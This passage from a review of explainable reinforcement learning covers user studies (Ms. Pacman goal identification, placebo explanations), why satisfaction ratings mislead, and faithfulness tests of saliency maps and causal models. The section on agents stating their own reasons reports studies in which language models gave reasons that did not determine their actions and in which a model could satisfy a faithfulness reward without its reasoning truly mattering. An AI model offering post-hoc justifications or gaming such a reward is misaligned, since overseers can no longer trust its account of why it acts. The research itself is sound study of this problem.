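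The 2023 article makes more careful claims than some of the people who cite it. It warns that a person may feel satisfied even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed, and recommends using several kinds of measure together. It also proposes the testable hypothesis that satisfying explanations will improve people's performance.

### Identifying Ms. Pacman's goal

Towers and colleagues collected ratings and answers from the same 100 people. They used Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player steers through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Energy pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different reward:

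- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive: +0.5 for each moment alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for each moment alive.

Participants saw a position from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, chose that agent's goal from the four, and said how confident they were. Everyone answered four questions with each of four explanation methods, in random order. After each set of four questions, they rated their overall confidence, how easy it was to identify the goals, and how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

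| Explanation | Goals identified | Understanding | Ease | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 | 3.48 |
| Summary of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 | 2.94 |
| Text naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 | 3.25 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 | 2.98 |
| Blind guessing | 25% | – | – | – |

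The videos clearly helped. With them, 44 of the 100 participants identified at least three of the four goals, compared with about five expected from guessing. With each of the other methods, between 5 and 9 participants did so. Nobody answered more than nine of the 16 questions correctly.

Even the videos worked better for some goals than for others. People recognised the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent slightly more often than they recognised it. An agent seeking pills also eats the dots in its way, so a short video can fit both goals.

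The reward summaries came second because of one goal. With them, participants correctly identified the agent trying to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, but averaged about 30% on the other three. The agent trying to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus signs could identify it. With the next-action text, participants did best on survival, at 46.5%, and averaged about 23% on the rest. But across all the agents, they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions, or 36%. Someone choosing "survive" at random that often would get about 36% of the survival questions right.

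With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people think matter for a goal differ from those the neural network uses. A ghost highlighted on the map might be something for the agent to eat, avoid or run into.

### Four methods and a correlation of 0.4

Participants gave the next-action text almost the same understanding rating as the videos, 3.50 against 3.56, although it led to little more than half as many correct answers. The reward summaries came second for accuracy and last for all three ratings. A rank correlation condenses such comparisons into one number by comparing the order of the methods on each measure:

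ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. By accuracy, the order is videos, reward summaries, next-action text, saliency maps. By understanding, it is videos, next-action text, saliency maps, reward summaries. The videos are first on both lists, the reward summaries differ by two places, and the other two methods differ by one place each. The squares add up to 6, so

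ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × 15) = 0.4

Ease and overall confidence put the methods in the same order as understanding, so they also give 0.4.

We can conclude very little from a correlation of 0.4 across four pairs. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, and 9 of those would give a correlation of 0.4 or more. Even a perfect match would occur by chance once in 24 times. The correlation is also below 1 only because of the reward summaries, since the other three methods are in the same order on both lists. Without the summaries, the correlation would have been 1, and a researcher might have concluded that ratings are an excellent guide.

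Towers and colleagues therefore also look at individual participants, and report that people who rated a method higher for ease or understanding did not identify more goals with it. This is better evidence because it compares 100 people instead of four methods, but each person's score is rough. Somebody with an even chance on every question would get all four right or all four wrong one time in eight. Such noise makes a real relationship look weaker than it is, and may hide a weak one. If they ran the study again, Towers and colleagues would consider showing each person three methods and asking ten or twelve questions about each.

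They would also add attention checks. Participants had to pass comprehension questions before each method, but nothing stopped them from clicking through the rest. The total time people spent on the questions correlated with their accuracy at 0.325, so some of the low scores may come from people who rushed, and their ratings would also mean little.

### Confident and wrong

The participants' confidence in each answer allows a more detailed comparison, since there are 400 answers for each method. The extreme levels contain few answers, so the table groups the two lowest levels together and the two highest together. Each cell gives the number of answers and the share that were right.

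| Explanation | Unconfident or very unconfident | Neutral | Confident or very confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 38% of 37 | 49% of 92 | 57% of 271 |
| Reward summaries | 35% of 88 | 33% of 132 | 37% of 180 |
| Next-action text | 33% of 51 | 29% of 129 | 28% of 220 |
| Saliency maps | 18% of 97 | 25% of 115 | 24% of 188 |

People who watched the videos had some idea of when they understood the agent, since their accuracy generally rose with their confidence. On the original five levels, accuracy was 31.2% for "unconfident", 48.9% and 55.9% for the next two levels, and 60.3% for "very confident". The exception was "very unconfident", at 80%, but that category had only five answers.

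With the other three methods, people's confidence was not a reliable sign that their answers were right. Accuracy barely changed with confidence for the reward summaries. With the saliency maps, unconfident answers were less accurate than the rest, but confident ones were no better than guesses. Towers and colleagues say the next-action text showed the opposite pattern to the videos, with accuracy falling as confidence rose. The fall was about 6 percentage points, and with only 51 answers in the unconfident group, it could easily be chance.

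Across all four methods, participants were confident or very confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38% of those were right. Excluding the videos, they were confident or very confident about 588 answers and right about 29% of them, compared with 28% when they were unconfident. Towers and colleagues call this overconfidence. The word needs some care, because "confident" on a five-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular percentage. If participants had given percentages, researchers could have checked whether about 70% of the answers given at 70% were right. Still, participants were overconfident about the next-action text by any sensible meaning of "very confident", since only 10 of the 48 answers they gave that rating were right.

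Overconfidence matters more than a low score. A developer who can't tell what an agent is trying to do will probably run more tests, but one who is sure of the wrong goal may approve the agent. For example, the developer might read that the agent will go left and feel sure that it is avoiding a ghost, when it is actually looking for one. Gyevnar and Towers argue more generally that users with strong incorrect beliefs about an agent can be worse off than users who had no explanation.

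### Is it fair to ask about the goal?

One possible objection to the test is that the two weakest methods, saliency maps and sentences about the next action, each explain only a single move, which could fit many goals. For example, an agent may step left to reach a dot or to avoid a ghost. The videos and reward summaries describe what the agent expects to happen later, and those later events reveal its goal.

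Asking about the next action instead would have reversed the result. The next-action text contains the answer, so it would have scored close to 100%, and the videos would probably have scored much lower. The study can therefore show only that videos are better explanations for someone who wants to know an agent's goal. Towers and colleagues chose the question with one such person in mind, a developer looking for a fault.

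Gyevnar and Towers also propose that a plain description of the agent's next action could serve as the "no explanation" condition in a study. On that view, the 28.7% for the text is mainly a baseline for the other methods. The videos scored 24 percentage points higher and the reward summaries 6 points higher, while the saliency maps scored lower. The Ms. Pacman study had no group without explanations, so the text is the closest it has to a comparison group.

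Even if the question is an unfair test of a saliency map, that doesn't justify the ratings. The understanding item asked participants how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. People who had just read four sentences about single moves could have answered that these helped little, but they gave an average rating of 3.50.

The answer key has the usual weakness of goal questions, since Towers and colleagues saw the agents occasionally make moves that did not serve their goals. Longer training would reduce this problem, but the problem affects all four methods and is unlikely to have changed their ranking.

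### Two earlier studies with other questions

Towers and colleagues compare their findings with two 2023 studies, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues. Both groups also trained agents on different rewards and tested whether people could tell them apart. According to Towers and colleagues, Septon's group tested explanations of single decisions combined with explanations of an agent's overall behaviour. Huber's group tested a method that generates pictures of the game with the smallest visual change that would make the agent choose another action.

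| Study | What participants had to decide | Success by blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Septon and colleagues | Which of two agents is better | 50% |
| Huber and colleagues | Which two sources of reward matter most to the agent | 33% with three sources on the list, 10% with five |
| Towers and colleagues | Which of four goals the agent has | 25% |

The three questions test different kinds of understanding. A participant can often pick the better of two agents by noticing that one plays badly, without knowing what either is trying to do. That is enough for a customer choosing between two delivery robots. Huber's question tests more of what a participant understands about the agent's priorities, which is useful to an engineer who suspects that a reward has the wrong weight. But it has the same problem as the Ms. Pacman test, because each altered picture explains one action and the question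 is about priorities over a whole game.

According to Towers and colleagues, people in all three studies performed poorly but felt confident, and their ratings had little or no relation to their accuracy. Towers and colleagues see this as a problem for the whole field because it occurred with very different explanations and tasks. They give no figures for the two earlier studies, so their summary doesn't show how poorly people performed or how many took part. Huber and André worked on both earlier studies, so the evidence also comes from fewer than three separate research groups.

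### Explanations with nothing in them

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared three conditions: no explanation, an "actionable" explanation with information the reader could use later, and a placebo, which sounds like an explanation but adds nothing. The placebo works like the sugar pill in a drug trial, which researchers use to find out how much of a drug's effect comes from taking a pill at all.

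Mechanical Turk workers solved chess puzzles, each with one correct sequence of two moves. They first practised on up to ten puzzles. When they made a wrong move, an AI assistant recommended the right one. In the placebo group, it added a remark such as "This move is the most advantageous", which anyone would assume of a recommended move. In the actionable group, it might add "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (a fork attacks two pieces at once). Participants then solved up to five puzzles without help.

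The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so a solution in two moves and 32 seconds scores 1/√64 = 0.125. In the test, the actionable group averaged 0.129, the placebo group 0.102 and the group without explanations 0.110. For someone who needs two moves, 0.129 corresponds to about 30 seconds and 0.102 to about 48. The actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebo group (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than the group without explanations.

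After the test, 96 people rated their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale. The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.50), their satisfaction with the assistant (p = 0.85) or how helpful they found its explanations (p = 0.21). The actionable group seemed to rate the explanations as slightly less helpful than the placebo group did. The ratings alone therefore gave no reason to prefer the explanation about the fork.

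The performance result also has weaknesses. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes, which left 70 participants. They kept 56% or 57% of attempts in each group, so the filter probably did not favour any group. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the statistical test counted people or attempts, and treating one person's attempts as independent would make the p-value too small.

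The ratings also contradict the abstract's claim that the study shows most explanations will increase satisfaction, whatever their quality. The placebo group was no more satisfied than the group that got no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

The paper doesn't state that RL produced the assistant's recommendations or describe how the assistant chose its moves. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. Participants learned about chess tactics rather than about the behaviour of an agent, so the study is evidence about ratings of explanations in general and doesn't test any method for explaining an RL agent.

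### When no difference is found

The chess study found no clear difference in satisfaction between the placebo and actionable groups (p = 0.85), but its sample may have been too small to detect one. With 32 people in the placebo group and 35 in the actionable group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. It could easily have missed a moderate preference for the actionable explanations, so the result doesn't show that the two groups were equally satisfied.

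A larger study by the same researchers, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), addresses part of this objection. In it, 189 people chose the age at which members of invented households should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. A public calculator supplied the correct ages, so this study did not involve an RL agent either. After a practice scenario, the placebo group might read that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for the person. The actionable group read that the person has a long lifespan and should file later to get higher monthly payments.

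In the test, the actionable group's answers were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. As in the chess study, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but its advantage over the group without explanations was not quite significant (p = 0.07). It earned significantly higher bonuses than both, because the bonus rewarded answers within a few years of the correct age.

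Shymanski and colleagues used an equivalence test to find out whether the ratings were the same. They decided that a difference of less than half a point on the seven-point scale was too small to matter, then tested whether they could rule out a difference of half a point or more in either direction. A study can claim that the groups are equivalent only if it rules out a difference that large in both directions.

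| Rating | Actionable against placebo: different? | Equivalent within half a point? | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant | No (p = 0.84) | Yes (p = 0.048) | −0.07 |
| Satisfaction with the practice | No (p = 0.45) | Not shown (p = 0.25) | −0.39 |
| How much the explanations helped | No (p = 0.09) | Not shown (p = 0.42) | −0.32 |

Only satisfaction with the assistant passed the equivalence test, and it did so narrowly. Results for the other two ratings were inconclusive, showing neither a difference nor equivalence. The actionable group rated the explanations' helpfulness about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and a larger sample might have confirmed that people noticed the better explanations.

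The last column shows that people who made smaller errors gave significantly higher ratings for the practice and for the explanations' help, which counts against the view that ratings are worthless. But they filled in the questionnaire after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus after every scenario. People who had seen their bonuses add up had good reason to say that the practice prepared them well, whichever explanations they had read. The Ms. Pacman paper describes no such feedback, so part of the difference between the two studies may come from whether people knew how they had done. Researchers can check this by collecting ratings both before and after the test.

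### What ratings are good for

Ratings are weakest as evidence that people understand an agent. In the Ms. Pacman study, participants gave a sentence about one move nearly the same rating for understanding as a video that led to almost twice as many correct answers. In the Social Security study, people were as satisfied with an assistant that taught them nothing as with one that taught them something. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings may depend on the participants and the wording of each question, which makes the ratings hard to reproduce.

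In the StarCraft II, coffee and robot-team studies, however, the explanations that led to better answers also earned higher ratings on several items. One possible reason is that people in the weaker condition could see that something was missing, such as detail or any explanation at all, while nothing is visibly missing from a placebo. If so, ratings can help identify explanations that look inadequate, but not those that only look adequate. High averages with nothing to compare them with, like those in the CausalXRL study, would then be weak evidence of understanding.

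Defenders of ratings can reply that ratings were never meant to measure understanding. Gyevnar and Towers themselves accept that ratings show which explanations people prefer and how readily they might adopt them. A developer who knows what people dislike can often fix it. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), a study outside RL, people were most satisfied with explanations they also rated as feasible, consistent, complete and trustworthy, and that were neither too simple nor too complex.

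Ratings can also show that an explanation takes effort to understand, even when people answer accurately. The reward summaries in the Ms. Pacman study had the second-highest accuracy and the lowest ratings. They were the most technical of the four explanations, and readers had to know what a reward is and how an agent adds rewards up over time. Several participants wrote that the explanations or the survey had confused them. The low ratings probably reflect how hard the summaries were to read. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed this difficulty and ranked the summaries above the next-action text.

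Researchers still need to know what affects satisfaction ratings. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, a study of an AI system for medical diagnosis, people who received explanations of particular decisions were more satisfied than people who received no explanation, but people who received only a general account of the system at the start were not. The researchers suggest that the ratings reflect the immediate situation rather than how well people understand the system overall. That would fit the high ratings for the next-action text, which was brief, concrete and about the move on the screen.

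Even when researchers want to know whether people are willing to use a system, a rating is only a substitute for watching what they do. *Measures for explainable AI* proposes testing how easy it is to get prospective users to adopt a system, and calls this perhaps the most direct test of the system's performance. In a study with Ms. Pacman, researchers could show everyone all four kinds of explanation and then let each person choose one for the remaining questions. If most people chose the next-action text, the researchers would know that people are likely to use it, and also that people who use it identify the goal about as accurately as if they were guessing.

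## Whether an answer is true of the agent

An answer can read well, satisfy people and help them predict the agent, and still be wrong about why the agent acts as it does. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drives the agent's behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to a person. People can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but researchers have to test the agent to judge faithfulness.

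### A robot that follows the wall

Suppose the delivery robot never learned to recognise water. In every corridor where it trained, the wall happened to bend around the puddle, so a robot that kept close to the wall took the dry detour. Keeping close to the wall earned the same return of 4 as looking out for wet tiles, so training couldn't distinguish the two habits.

A user asks why a robot left the direct route, and an explanation method answers, "It avoids the wet tile." This answer fits every trip the user has seen, but the robot would make the same detour if the tile were dry.

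| Corridor | Prediction from "It avoids the wet tile" | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Wet tile, wall leads along the detour | Detour | Detour |
| Dry tile, wall leads along the detour | Straight on | Detour |
| Wet tile, wall leads straight on | Detour | Straight on |
| Dry tile, wall leads straight on | Straight on | Straight on |

To expose the false answer, researchers can ask what the robot would do if the tile were dry, then dry the tile and run the robot. If they instead work out the correct answer from the rewards, they will expect the robot to go straight on and will accept the false explanation. They also have to keep the wall unchanged, because in another corridor with a dry floor and a straight wall, the robot goes straight on and the explanation looks right again.

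The other standard questions don't expose the mistake in the corridors the robot usually encounters. Asked "Why not straight on?", a participant gives another answer about the puddle. Asked "When does it take a detour?", the participant gives the rule "when the direct route is wet", which fits every trip so far. On the goal question, the participant even gets a point for saying that the robot is trying to stay dry, because the designers did penalise wet tiles.

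An explanation method can make this mistake even when it works as designed. The reward method got full marks for its "why" answer in the earlier comparison, but it only adds up the rewards along each route. Those rewards are the same for both robots, so the method would give the same answer about the wall-following robot and get the same marks.

### Two checks that need no participants

Researchers can have a program predict the agent's actions from the explanation alone, and count how often the predictions are right:

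agreement = (1/N) × Σ 1[E(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)]

N is the number of test states, E(sᵢ) is the action that follows from the explanation in state sᵢ, and π(sᵢ) is the action the agent takes. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't.

Suppose researchers record 100 trips by the wall-following robot. On 90 of them the tile is wet and the wall leads along the detour. On the other 10 the tile is dry, and the wall leads along the detour on 5 of these and straight on for the other 5. "It avoids the wet tile" predicts 95 of the 100 trips correctly, but so does the trivial rule "It always takes the detour", which explains nothing. With 25 trips in each of the four corridors in the table, both would be correct on only 50% of trips. Researchers therefore need to report which states they tested and how well a trivial rule would have done.

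Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the explanation identifies the real cause. If the water and the bend in the wall always occur together in the test states, an explanation based on either one will predict every action, no matter how many such states are tested.

Researchers can separate the two with an intervention test, in which they change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same and rerun the agent. Drying the tile is an example. This test can also mislead, because a robot might take the detour either when it detects water or when the wall bends. If the wall bends, drying the tile would change nothing, even though the robot does react to water. Researchers would need to test the robot in all four corridors to find this out. A change can also create a situation unlike anything in the agent's training, such as a corridor without walls, where its behaviour may reveal little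 about its usual reasons.

### How well three methods predict the agent

Madumal and colleagues tested how well action influence models, the method behind their StarCraft II explanations, predict the agent's actions. A program uses each of the model's equations to predict the next value of a variable, finds the variable that would change most, and predicts the action attached to that variable's equation. This assumes that the agent takes the action with the biggest effect, which Madumal and colleagues call an approximation. The published procedure also doesn't rescale the variables, so a variable that runs into the hundreds could outweigh one that only goes up to ten.

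Using linear regression to fit the equations, they got these results:

| Task | Number of actions | Actions predicted correctly | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 25% |
| CartPole | 2 | 83.8% | 50% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 69.7% | 33% |
| LunarLander | 4 | 68.4% | 25% |
| Taxi | 6 | 68.2% | 17% |
| BipedalWalker | Continuous | 56.9% | – |

The method did worst on BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot whose continuous range of movements the model can't handle accurately. The StarCraft II score was high, at 94.7%, but Madumal and colleagues don't report how often a program would be right if it always named the agent's most common action. If the agent spent most of the game attacking, the score would be much less impressive.

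The evaluation was meant to test whether the models were "faithful to the problem", which differs from being faithful to the agent. The equations describe what actions do in the game. Barracks lead to army units whoever is playing, so a chain can be correct about StarCraft II but wrong about why this agent built barracks.

Zhang and colleagues compared CausalXRL, their causal-graph method, with two simpler programs that predict the action directly from the state:

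| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL was the most accurate on three of the four tasks, and the decision tree was the most accurate on CartPole. But it's hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the causal arrows. The test included only moments at which the local model had an arrow pointing to the action, so the scores don't cover the rest of the agent's behaviour. The program that made the predictions also used variables that aren't causes in the global graph, so it did not predict from the explanation alone. The graphs in this test also differed from the ones that expert players studied in the same paper, because the test graphs included the agent's actions, while the players' graphs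 linked numbers of units and buildings.

Zhang and colleagues intend the graphs to match the policy's behaviour over the recorded games, "rather than to recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations".

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested whether the extra networks behind Experiential Explanations, one for each source of reward, would together choose the same action as the agent. When they added the positive influences and subtracted the negative ones, the result matched the agent's action 72% of the time. A classifier trained on the influence values matched it 76% of the time. In states where at least one influence was above 0.1, agreement rose to 83%, and at higher thresholds it passed 90%.

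Alabdulkarim and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is very high when decisions are most important. However, they define an important state by the strength of the influences, which come from the networks they are testing. The results show that the networks match the agent best where the networks' output is strongest. A state where the agent faces a serious choice but the networks' output is weak would not count as important.

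In a second experiment, with the survival game Crafter, they compared values instead of actions. Over nine test runs on one map, the combined influences differed from the agent's own estimates by about 3%. Even a difference this small can change an action. In an example from their first experiment, the average values of the two routes were 9.84 and 9.66, less than 2% apart.

None of these scores comes from changing a supposed cause and checking whether the agent then acts differently. In one simulated change, Zhang and colleagues had the agent produce more heavy units, and one of these destroyed an enemy heavy unit. This confirmed an effect in the game but didn't show why the agent builds heavy units when nobody interferes.

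### Stories told from saliency maps

Researchers have used intervention tests on the saliency maps of game-playing agents. To make a map, a program typically blurs or masks a small area of the screen and measures how much the network's output changes. The map is therefore already the result of an experiment on pixels. People go beyond that result when they use the bright areas to explain what the agent has learned.

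Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three stories themselves, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects or change numbers directly.

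In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and skilled agents open a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the explanation were right, the tunnel should have stayed about equally bright, but it dimmed when they moved it left and brightened when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern. The map depended on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent recognises tunnels in general. The researchers didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, so they didn't rule out that it aims at a tunnel in the usual place.

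In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the agent's own figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less, typically because it died early, but the score's brightness changed over time in almost the same way as before. The map correctly identified something that affects the agent, but nobody could have worked out the effect from it.

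People watching the Amidar maps also thought that enemies were brighter near the agent. The researchers checked this for five enemies over 1,000 frames and found a statistically significant relationship for only two. Both relationships were weak, and they ran in opposite directions. Moving the enemies closer or further away hardly changed their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for coming up with ideas about an agent, which researchers should then test. Their evidence shows that sensible explanations based on these maps can be wrong, but it can't show how often, because it comes from two games and agents trained with one algorithm.

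Saulières describes a 2022 evaluation of five methods that make saliency maps by altering the image. The researchers scrambled the agent's network layer by layer and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the agent has learned. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) introduces a new saliency method and reports better faithfulness scores than five alternatives across six RL environments. But these scores also depend on researchers' choices. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that results vary with how large an area the researchers alter and what they put in its place.

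According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically produce maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that nobody can verify an explanation of a complex system without independent knowledge of how the system works. When a simple model imitates an agent, high agreement shows only that it matches another black box. They therefore rebuilt the Atari games console, a complex machine whose workings engineers know completely, in a form that suits modern explanation methods. Their two versions reproduced the memory and screen of a reference emulator exactly on 64 games. If an explanation attributes a pixel to a particular byte of memory, researchers can check whether that is true, though Maier and colleagues have so far tried this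 only in a small qualitative study. The console is also not a trained agent, and a method that explains it correctly might still fail on a neural network.

### Computed scores and people's judgements

Researchers often score counterfactual explanations with automated metrics, such as how many features the explanation changes, partly because metrics are cheaper than user studies. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics with people's ratings. The study covered classifiers for mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, not RL agents.

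Each explanation showed a case next to an altered version that the classifier would put in a different class. For example, a mushroom might change from poisonous to edible if its smell were different. The researchers had 167 people rate 85 explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, then averaged the ratings. Of the seven metrics, only one had a noticeable correlation with the average rating, at 0.31. It compares how close the altered case lies to examples of its new class and to those of other classes. The correlations for the other six metrics were below 0.1.

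The results also differed between datasets. For the mushrooms, several metrics had moderate to strong correlations with ratings, mostly negative. For obesity levels, the correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease, none was significant. Combining metrics didn't help either. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of prediction program, and on average each kind did worse than guessing the mean rating every time.

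They take the mushroom results to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. The opposite may be true, because their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. The correlations are equally strong either way. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, so it may have missed weak relationships between some metrics and ratings within a dataset.

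Liedeker and colleagues used only valid explanations, in which the listed changes did switch the classifier's output, so the low correlations don't show that the explanations were false. All 85 were true in that narrow sense, and people still liked some better than others. A metric that predicted the ratings perfectly would therefore measure what people like, and researchers would still have to rerun the classifier to check whether an explanation was correct.

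### Agents that state their own reasons

The reasons a language model writes out before it acts can be read as an answer to "why", but they may not be true of the model. Developers now train many of these models with RL, for example by rewarding answers that a program can verify. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the reasoning of models trained this way is more faithful than that of other models, but still unfaithful at times. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's stated plan may be a plausible justification that did not determine its actions.

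*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found that language models playing poker nearly always carried out the decision they stated. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained specifically to reason, acted against its stated decision in 1.4% of the responses that gave one in the required form, which were 62% of its responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 0.7% of the time. A cruder program that searched Haiku's text for phrases such as "should raise" gave a rate of 26.4%, mostly because it counted moves the model had mentioned and rejected as decisions.

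The models' decisions followed less reliably from their reasons. Wang also had the models write down their chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, and the rule for using the two numbers. In one case, Haiku put its chance at 42% and the break-even point at 16.7%, and gave a rule under which it should raise, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Someone who had read the numbers and the rule would have predicted the wrong move. Haiku misapplied its own rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11%), almost always by playing too cautiously. Such mistakes made up a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could classify, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

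In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent settles on a move. Their agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the agent explicitly committed to a move in the text, and in all but one its choice had settled before that point. Much of the later text may therefore justify a choice the agent had already made.

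The reasoning still affected the agent's moves, because when Okcu and colleagues gave it reasoning from a different decision, its move followed that reasoning. But the agent sometimes acted against facts it could report correctly. In three examples it walked into a wall, although it said the way was blocked when the researchers asked it separately. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

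Some evidence also suggests that stated reasons help with prediction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model read a language model's explanation of one answer and predicted the first model's answer to a related question. The explanations were useful for predicting every model in the study. However, the study tested answers to questions, not an agent's actions over time, and it has the same weakness as other prediction checks.

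*Why2Speak* (2026) reports that rewarding faithfulness during training did not measurably improve the faithfulness of a model's stated reasons. The model chose actions, and the reward measured how much those actions depended on its written reasoning. One possible reason for the result is that the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some text, whatever the text said. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's actions when they delete the reasoning with its actions when they replace it with filler.

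## Whether people do better with the explanation

An engineer wants to correct a robot, a dispatcher has to decide when to rely on it, and a porter has to share a corridor with it, but few people outside a study have to answer questions about it. Gyevnar and Towers use "actionability" for an explanation's ability to change what people do, and they want researchers to measure it by observing behaviour. An explanation that leads a dispatcher to make worse decisions is actionable by this definition, so researchers also have to check whether the change is an improvement.

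### From a good answer to a good decision

A researcher who has only scored participants' answers needs three assumptions to conclude that an explanation is useful:

1. The explanation improved people's answers.
2. The answers improved because people had a better mental model, meaning their own picture of how the agent works.
3. People with a better mental model make better decisions.

A comparison group can show whether the explanation improved the answers, but not how. In the coffee-agent study, for example, understanding the agent may have contributed little to the higher scores.

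Even an accurate mental model may not help with the decision someone faces. A dispatcher may know exactly when the delivery robot takes a detour and still not know whether to give an urgent parcel to the robot or to a human porter. That choice depends on how long each would take and how often the robot drops things, and the rule about puddles covers neither. She may also foresee a pointless detour but have no way to stop it.

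If each assumption has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. But low scores on questions about an agent don't prove that an explanation is useless, because an explanation can also help people who have learned nothing about the agent, as the chess hints in the placebo study did.

### Scoring a team

Gyevnar and Towers propose three measures for people and agents working together. They reuse their game with the soldier, but now a person can control a villager who farms.

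The simplest measure is the team's score on the task. For example, if the soldier announces that it is about to cross the bridge because a skeleton is approaching from the south, the villager can move closer to the soldier and keep farming, and the team should finish with more points.

Researchers can also count conflicts, such as when partners block each other, attempt the same job or misunderstand a message. Without explanations, the soldier and the villager might stay together all day, which keeps the villager safe but may prevent any farming. Gyevnar and Towers consider conflict a practical problem that is hard to measure. If both partners walk to the well, somebody has to decide whether they are duplicating work or one is guarding the other.

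The last measure is time. If two teams do equally well, the faster one is better, but a fast team isn't necessarily an effective one. People also need time to read an explanation, so an explanation that prevents mistakes may still slow the team down.

Gyevnar and Towers warn that a team can get a good score without any explanation. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study with 119 participants, changing the agent raised both scores and trust ratings. Teams scored significantly higher with an agent that adapts to its partner than with either of two other agents, and people trusted the adaptive agent more than they trusted one of the others.

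Suppose a porter and the delivery robot deliver 30 parcels an hour. The manufacturer supplies a better robot that also explains its route, and the pair now deliver 36. If they deliver 35 with the new robot's explanations switched off, the explanations account for only one of the six extra parcels.

### A robot that names what it misunderstands

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested whether an explanation helps people correct a robot. Their robot arm learns to carry a mug of coffee across a table from demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm by hand. From these it estimates a reward, which is a weighted sum of the features that matter:

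R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + θ₄φ₄

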